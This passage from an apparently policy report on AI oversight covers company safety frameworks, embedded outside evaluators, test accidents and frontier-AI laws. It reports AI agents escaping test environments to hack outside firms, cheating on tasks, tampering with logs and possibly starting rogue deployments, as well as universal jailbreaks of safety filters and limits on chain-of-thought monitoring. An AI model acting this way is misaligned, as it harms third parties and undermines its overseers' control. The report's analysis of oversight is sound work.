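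People could catch xAI only because it had set a numerical threshold, run the test and published the result. A company with vague thresholds is much harder to catch, and DeepSeek, which has no framework, has no such rule to break. Ranking companies by their known violations would therefore penalise those that made the most specific promises and give companies a reason to remove numbers from their frameworks, as Google DeepMind did.

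Companies have sometimes acted on unwelcome results, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In August, OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the earlier Astra model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A company's response to a test result is harder to assess when the result calls for judgement. OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours trying to get past a filter meant to stop GPT-5.3-Codex from helping with cyberattacks. They found six "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably defeat the filter whatever the user asks for. Other testers found 132 cases that the filter should have blocked but did not. Britain's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours that succeeded on 78% of a set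 of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each.

OpenAI published all of this in the system card, which is good evidence that companies do report unflattering results. It still released the model, reasoning that it would fix the gaps, that its monitoring could catch users who got past the filter, and that new universal jailbreaks would be "challenging" to find. Ten hours seems too short to support that last claim, although the institute's staff are experts and most users are not. Because the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a reader can disagree with the decision but cannot show that OpenAI broke its own rule.

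### Whether the results were right

A company can keep its promises and act on its test results but still misjudge how dangerous a model is. Usually nobody finds out unless something goes wrong. Several of the known mistakes were about whether a test was safe to run, rather than what a model could do.

OpenAI's July test was one of these, and Google had a similar accident in May 2026. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers, asked Gemini to obtain information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. Someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that in one run the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected network. In two others it found login details in public code repositories and used them to break into two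 more companies.

Irregular had also taken part in tests that led to similar break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular told Google about the May break-ins only in late July, after the news about Hugging Face. Its independence from the developers did not prevent these accidents, so moving the testing to outsiders would not make it safe unless they were also good at containing models.

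Outside checks have sometimes given a company's results partial support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the July break-in, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting this kind of behaviour. But OpenAI ran the July test without its software for monitoring agents' reasoning, so its ability to detect misbehaviour was of little use there, even if METR was right about it.

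### What disclosed failures can tell us

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had broken into other organisations during testing. OpenAI also disclosed a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Anthropic found break-ins in its own records and could have kept quiet about them.

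Such admissions are more believable than reassuring claims, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing accident. They also suggest that some people inside these companies are looking for problems and can get them published. But a company could still admit some failures and hide worse ones.

Google, by contrast, did not publicly disclose the Gemini break-ins, which it learned of in late July, until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. It did notify the three companies and federal authorities. According to the Tribune, Google argued that the public did not need to know because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. That is some evidence in the model's favour, but the model had already broken in, and other developers' customers and regulators could have learned from the accident.

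In two of these five cases, the public first heard about the break-in from someone other than the AI's developer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the break-in before OpenAI had noticed that its agents were responsible. Google knew about its model's break-ins and decided not to announce them. A company's own reports therefore cover only the accidents that it notices and chooses to disclose.

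This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Suppose one company has ten accidents in a year, notices eight and reports six. Another has 30, notices ten and reports two. The second company had three times as many accidents, but the public would probably conclude from the reports that it was safer. The reported numbers are only a minimum, and a company that has reported nothing may be careful, unobservant or secretive.

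The accidents that become public are also not typical. A break-in has a victim, who may notice it and go to the press. But if a company wrongly concludes that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, people outside the company may never learn of the mistake. The known cases are therefore better evidence about how companies contain their agents than about whether they judge dangerous abilities correctly.

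Disclosure can also harm the company that makes it. A company that reads California's lawsuit against OpenAI may decide not to disclose its next accident. A drop in reported accidents in 2027 could therefore mean that companies had fewer accidents or that they had become more reluctant to admit them.

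## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see and publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its staff and internal systems. Such an evaluator might notice accidents that the staff overlook, and could report ones that executives would rather not announce. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

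Evaluators responded with a list of what they would need. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, contains five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No AI company owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with the companies, and no payment depends on what they find.
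2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
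4. The company does not retaliate when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure even then.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff. The only exception is sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which carry out this kind of evaluation and would benefit from generous terms. But the conditions would also constrain evaluators. An evaluator that also runs a consulting business, for example, might fail the first condition. The conditions are less strict than the system Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat, because a company could still choose and pay its own evaluator.

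### From approving the text to redacting it

METR worked under much tighter terms in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR (2026) could query the finished model and a version without the usual restrictions, and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers could not tell what, if anything, the teams had changed.

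METR had already obtained better terms for a larger project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

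None of the four companies could veto the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as notice, and made only minor edits in response. However, each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. Until a company had approved that information, it could also leave the project without METR telling anyone it had taken part, even if it left because it expected an embarrassing result.

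METR also described how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these choices makes the conclusions easier to trust. But regulators and customers would have found comparisons useful, and an evaluator with a secure right of access would have had less reason to avoid them.

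### Inside OpenAI in July and August

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, to its offices. The visit was supposed to last two days, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them more data and asked them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's team had roughly 1,300 extremely long records of agents' work to read, and gave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

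OpenAI also limited the investigation to what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. METR could therefore explain how the agents had organised the attack, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped it sooner, which was the more awkward question for the company.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR was allowed to say whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions, and it said they had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

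METR worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after an accident, and acknowledged that this affected its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator who depends on invitations has to weigh what the public learns about this accident against the chance of being allowed to investigate the next one. Aviation accident investigators with legal powers do not face this choice, because an airline cannot turn them away.

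Some people inside OpenAI had wanted METR to see more. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

In a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only under escort and on OpenAI's computers, which never left the building. They found weaknesses in the monitoring, and OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production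 safeguards, but they did not verify this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what kinds of material it had removed. Some secrecy was justified, because a detailed account of flaws in a monitoring system could help someone evade it. But a researcher can say that a redaction weakened the evidence for a conclusion without revealing the flaw, and METR had been able to do something similar in its report on Hugging Face.

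### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic then became more open in negotiations, and on 15 October it announced an agreement with METR that came much closer to the Forum's conditions.

The six METR employees working at Anthropic have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly call a redaction excessive as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would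 with a colleague working on similar risks. In return, the team must withhold what it learns even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. The outside review of one of the gravest dangers therefore has the weakest protection against interference. Details about weapons need careful handling, but Anthropic could redact them, as it does with sensitive material in METR's case. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom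 to publish after the review.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Forum's conditions permit such a fee if it does not depend on the findings. They would also require Accenture to have no other significant business with Anthropic, which is difficult for a consultancy with clients across the economy.

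The most important gap in METR's access is probably the architecture, or internal design, of Anthropic's models. The Forum's conditions do not allow an exception for architecture. Architecture matters because people often monitor AI agents by reading their chains of thought, which works only if a model has to write down its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cites architecture as crucial evidence in the Frontier Risk Report: none of the four companies' most capable models could reason at length without writing the steps down. If Anthropic adopted a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, METR might not find out from the documents available to it.

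Anthropic withholds this information because evaluators may also work with its rivals and could leak it. The worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Anthropic says it generally tries to share a model's architectural details when there is a strong enough reason and its own staff approve, so the company still decides when METR needs them.

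### OpenAI's promise and its November agreements

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

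Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six of its researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Tests designed to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

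Apollo can ask for evidence about these claims, but only for the models and periods it and OpenAI have agreed on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold or redact information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain how missing evidence affects them, though readers may have to trust its judgement where OpenAI has removed that evidence.

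OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is a useful protection, but an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would still have good reason not to talk to Apollo.

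METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI acknowledged this was less than METR had proposed in October. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training. It will work with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

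Goodfire's role looks least like an independent evaluation. Its researchers will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models and help fix faults during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a possible takeover gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

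| Engagement in 2026 | Access | Contact with staff | Control over publication | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February–March | Most capable internal models and non-public information | Staff at each company helped with the exercise | No veto, but companies could redact non-public information or leave silently | No fee |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, July–August | Six days on site, with agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work | OpenAI's staff answered questions | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR could say if this affected its conclusions | No fee, but about $400,000 in free model use |
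| METR and Redwood monitoring pilot, July–August | Internal code and documents, under escort | Some technical staff | Broad summary only, with redactions that the researchers could not disclose | METR's policy is to take no fee |
| Anthropic with METR, October | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto, and METR can publicly contest redactions | METR planned to use its own funds |
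| Anthropic with SecureBio and Faculty, October | More limited than METR's | Faculty's staff work inside Anthropic | SecureBio needs approval to publish | Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work |
| OpenAI with Apollo, November | Code, data and models relevant to four agreed claims | Employees chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | OpenAI usually offers assessors a fee that does not depend on the result |
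| OpenAI with METR, Transluce and Goodfire, November | One large training run for METR, approved material for Transluce, and models' internal workings for Goodfire | Transluce can speak only to approved researchers | They can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | As for Apollo, though METR's policy is to take no fee |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that under the November terms no evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Korbak, whom OpenAI had already dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

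OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

A narrow assignment has advantages. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to investigate in four months, while six people with unrestricted access to the company might spend much of that time working out where to look. But the July accident began with something no one had thought to check. An evaluator who could read staff messages might have come across the May sighting of the agents' message board and asked about it. An evaluator limited to four agreed claims and approved employees would have been much less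 likely to do so. The November terms could produce good evidence on the chosen subjects, but they do not give evaluators employee-like access in any ordinary sense.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

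The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". The Wall Street Journal reports that the company suspected the three researchers of passing secrets about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt, who had worked with Korbak on the Hugging Face investigation. Security officers examined the researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving any confidential information to The Information.

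OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed them.

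The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says the company failed to remove her access when she asked almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no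 problem with the access itself.

OpenAI has not published the evidence outsiders would need to tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone might break a rule about approved channels while doing work the company had assigned.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. Their account of colleagues' fears is second-hand, and they are in dispute with the company. Still, an employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job and does not know what he did wrong would have good reason to tell the next evaluator less.

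Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by listing what its employees must not share with METR and encouraging them to share the rest. The Forum's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation but do not mention employees who talk to evaluators.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

METR has enough money to turn down fees. CNBC reports that by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The free model use it received for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about 0.5% of the new commitments. METR benefits from such gifts, but it would not go bankrupt if OpenAI stopped giving them.

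Staffing is a tighter limit for METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time employees. The six at Anthropic are more than a tenth of them. If five developers each wanted a team that size, METR would have to commit 30 people, leaving few to do its own research or build new tests. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million in August. But it builds tests of how models perform on work in particular industries, which takes different skills from investigating a company's safety practices.

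Smaller evaluators may find it harder to refuse a company's money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many depend on the companies they assess. They add that individual assessors may own shares in a former employer or hope to work for a company they are evaluating.

METR's work at Anthropic is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep working with it. In May Anthropic published METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and METR replied that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and dropping it soon after such a review would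 have looked bad. A less prominent evaluator might have been dropped.

An evaluator can test a model without the company's permission if the company has released the model's weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that publish weights, as having "no company involvement". METR did not have to negotiate what it could publish about these models. But it still has to ask a company how it trained a model, what its staff do with unreleased models and how it monitors its agents, because the weights don't show this.

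That leaves evaluators most dependent on companies when they investigate what outsiders know least about. OpenAI can decide whether to invite Apollo back after its four months are over. The Accord doesn't prevent a company from replacing an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

A longer contract with fixed access and publication rights would give evaluators more security, especially if the company had to explain publicly why it ended the contract early. A legal right of access would give them even more. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Those examiners answer to the regulator, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot replace them.

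## What regulators can do with a verified claim

METR and Apollo work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under contract. Although neither reports to a government, their findings can still help regulators. Few regulators have the staff to test a frontier model, but they have lawyers, and several laws let them punish a company for false statements about safety. The difficulty is proving that a statement is false. An independent evaluation can provide that proof if the company made a definite claim.

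### One claim, from announcement to penalty

Suppose a developer announces that "our safeguards block help with biological weapons". Nobody could prove this wrong, because if a user did get useful help, the developer could reply that the help was minor or that it had never meant every request. A testable claim would specify the model version, the safeguards in use, what counts as help, and how hard the attackers tried. It might read, "Ten biologists each spent 40 hours attacking the version we released on 1 March, with its public safeguards on, and got no complete answers to any of our 300 restricted questions."

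That is a much smaller claim. If the questions are a fair sample, the result gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 similar questions would get through for attackers like these. It is little evidence of how the system would hold up against a more skilled attacker or one with a year to try, and it does not justify the word "block".

The company also needs evidence that other people can follow, including the questions, the answers, the attempts that worked and proof of which version the biologists attacked. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, which asks for similar evidence. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office their test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office can ask for more. Random selection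 keeps a company from submitting only reassuring examples.

An outside examiner can then repeat some of the 300 questions to check whether the company reported its results honestly, and can confirm that the tested version is the one on sale. The examiner should also attack the safeguards with new methods, since the company's biologists may have missed an easy attack. Nobody can yet reliably verify that safeguards will stop real attackers, so a careful examiner would confirm the sentence about the 300 questions but not the original announcement.

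If the claim is false, the company may have broken the law. California, New York and Illinois forbid frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Only large developers face fines. All three states excuse a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

The examiner's report affects that defence. If the examiner told the company in March that a simple trick defeats the safeguard, and the company repeats its claim in April, it can hardly plead good faith. If the examiner found nothing wrong, the company has a good defence even if the claim turns out to be false. This protects honest companies, but also any company that found a lenient examiner.

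A government can also use a verified claim without going to court. Brundage and colleagues want public bodies to require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

### What the four sets of rules require

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission says that few companies are affected. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed there would be five to 15 such companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, but can show in other ways that they do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the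 safety chapter might influence expectations for AI developers worldwide.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York had passed a different law, then amended it to resemble California's (amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues count Illinois as the third state to impose such duties (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

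| | EU (AI Act and safety chapter) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies offering models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California |
| What they publish | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
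| What they file | Unredacted frameworks and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours; a statement of who owns the company | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| Who checks | Outside evaluators, with two exemptions, and the AI Office | No outside check required | No outside check required | An auditor hired by the company each year |
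| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and freedom to reach conclusions | No definition | No definition | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York |
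| Main dates | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The New York date comes from the State Senate's codified version of the law. In the EU, models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can now demand information, inspect models and order recalls.

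The fines differ greatly. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion. A state could try to count each false statement as a separate violation, but it would need a great many violations to reach $1.5 billion. In the American states, publicity and the risk of further lawsuits will probably deter a large developer more than the fine.

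#### When a company in Europe can go without outside evaluators

The code requires companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release, unless one of two exemptions applies.

A company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. The new model must score no higher than the older one, apart from negligible differences, on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the company must know of nothing else that makes it materially more dangerous. The older model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on sale before the code came out. This exemption makes sense for a cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a company's new flagship, which normally scores higher than earlier models.

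A company can also go ahead if it searched for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. It must have started the search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and must treat the lack of outside testing as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators available, companies could come to rely on this exemption. They also have some influence over whether the search succeeds, since good evaluators may turn down a job with little time or poor access. The code requires adequate time and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas SecureBio had four for OpenAI's Astra.

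In both cases the company must justify itself in its report to the AI Office, which can disagree. The office normally receives that report by the day the model goes on sale, but it can let a company acting in good faith send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The office's objection might therefore come after the public has started using the model.

The code also gives evaluators rights after a model is released. Companies must provide free access to their most capable models on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. They cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those several evaluators have negotiated, but they cover only models on the market, so evaluators could not use them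 to enter a company and study a research prototype.

#### The Illinois audit

An earlier version of California's bill called for annual independent audits, according to a summary by LegiPlex, but the final law does not. It requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" using third parties, so a company might well comply by writing that it uses none.

Illinois requires an audit, which has "no analog" in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider move from disclosure to verification. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

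The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can limit note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

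The auditor has to check whether the company followed the law's rules, including the ban on false statements. Under a literal reading, an auditor in 2028 should check whether the company's claim about biological weapons was true, which could require new tests of the model. An auditor who read the law more narrowly might only compare the claim with the company's own results. Courts or the state will have to settle how much work the law requires.

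The law's test of independence is also narrow. It rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but apparently not one that earns most of its income from auditing that developer. The European definition is broader and would arguably exclude such an auditor as financially dependent on the developer. Illinois does require auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, so readers can at least take them into account.

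### Where regulators still take the company's word

The Illinois audit leaves the state dependent on the company in important ways. The company chooses the auditor, and the state does not license or assign auditors. Because the audit is a compliance review, a company with weak rules can pass. The company sends the state a redacted report, and even if officials ask to see more, it can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full report, and describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. The law exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. The EU's AI Office gets unredacted model reports unless national security law requires redactions.

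An auditor might learn more from employees than from documents, but the Illinois law guarantees access only to "materials". Its whistleblower section protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The section does not mention the auditor, so an employee who told the auditor that a test result was misleading would need protection from some other law.

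Officials in California and New York mostly receive documents that companies write about themselves. Each company summarises its assessments of internal risks, decides what the summary includes, and counts the calculations that determine whether the law covers a model. California's legislators seem to have noticed this problem. They told a state agency to consider, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions, whether outsiders could verify which companies the law covers.

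The company also makes the first decision on whether an accident is serious enough to report. The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same way. Most kinds involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe, and the July break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these. The other kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. METR found that the agents involved had tried to tamper with logs, so the break-in might qualify. But OpenAI could argue that this did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so the industry's best-known accident may fall outside the reporting rules.

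### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A company that voluntarily promises that its AI model is safe to win customers can be liable for deceiving them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and if it concerns something that would affect their choices. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

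This second rule is very useful for claims about AI. The FTC could act against the developer in the example by showing that the company had no adequate evidence when it announced that its safeguards work. It would not have to prove that the safeguards fail, which might require its own biologists. An outside evaluator's finding that the company's tests were too weak to support its conclusion would be strong evidence for such a case. METR made a finding of this kind in May about one section of an Anthropic risk report, although an honest disagreement between experts is very different from deception.

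The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order that binds the company for years and seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An AI company could face the same sequence, but several years is a long time to wait for a penalty when a safeguard does not work.

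Safety frameworks are harder to enforce this way than advertisements. OpenAI could argue that hardly any ChatGPT subscribers have read its *Preparedness Framework*, so a broken promise in it did not affect anyone's decision to subscribe. Large business customers might be more likely to rely on such a framework. The state laws avoid this problem by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a breach is a violation even if it misled no one. A company can still change its framework, although in Illinois the annual audit should make it harder to drop a commitment quietly.

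A publicly traded company also has to avoid misleading its investors, who can sue it themselves. That matters because none of the three state laws lets members of the public sue over a violation.

### The cases now open

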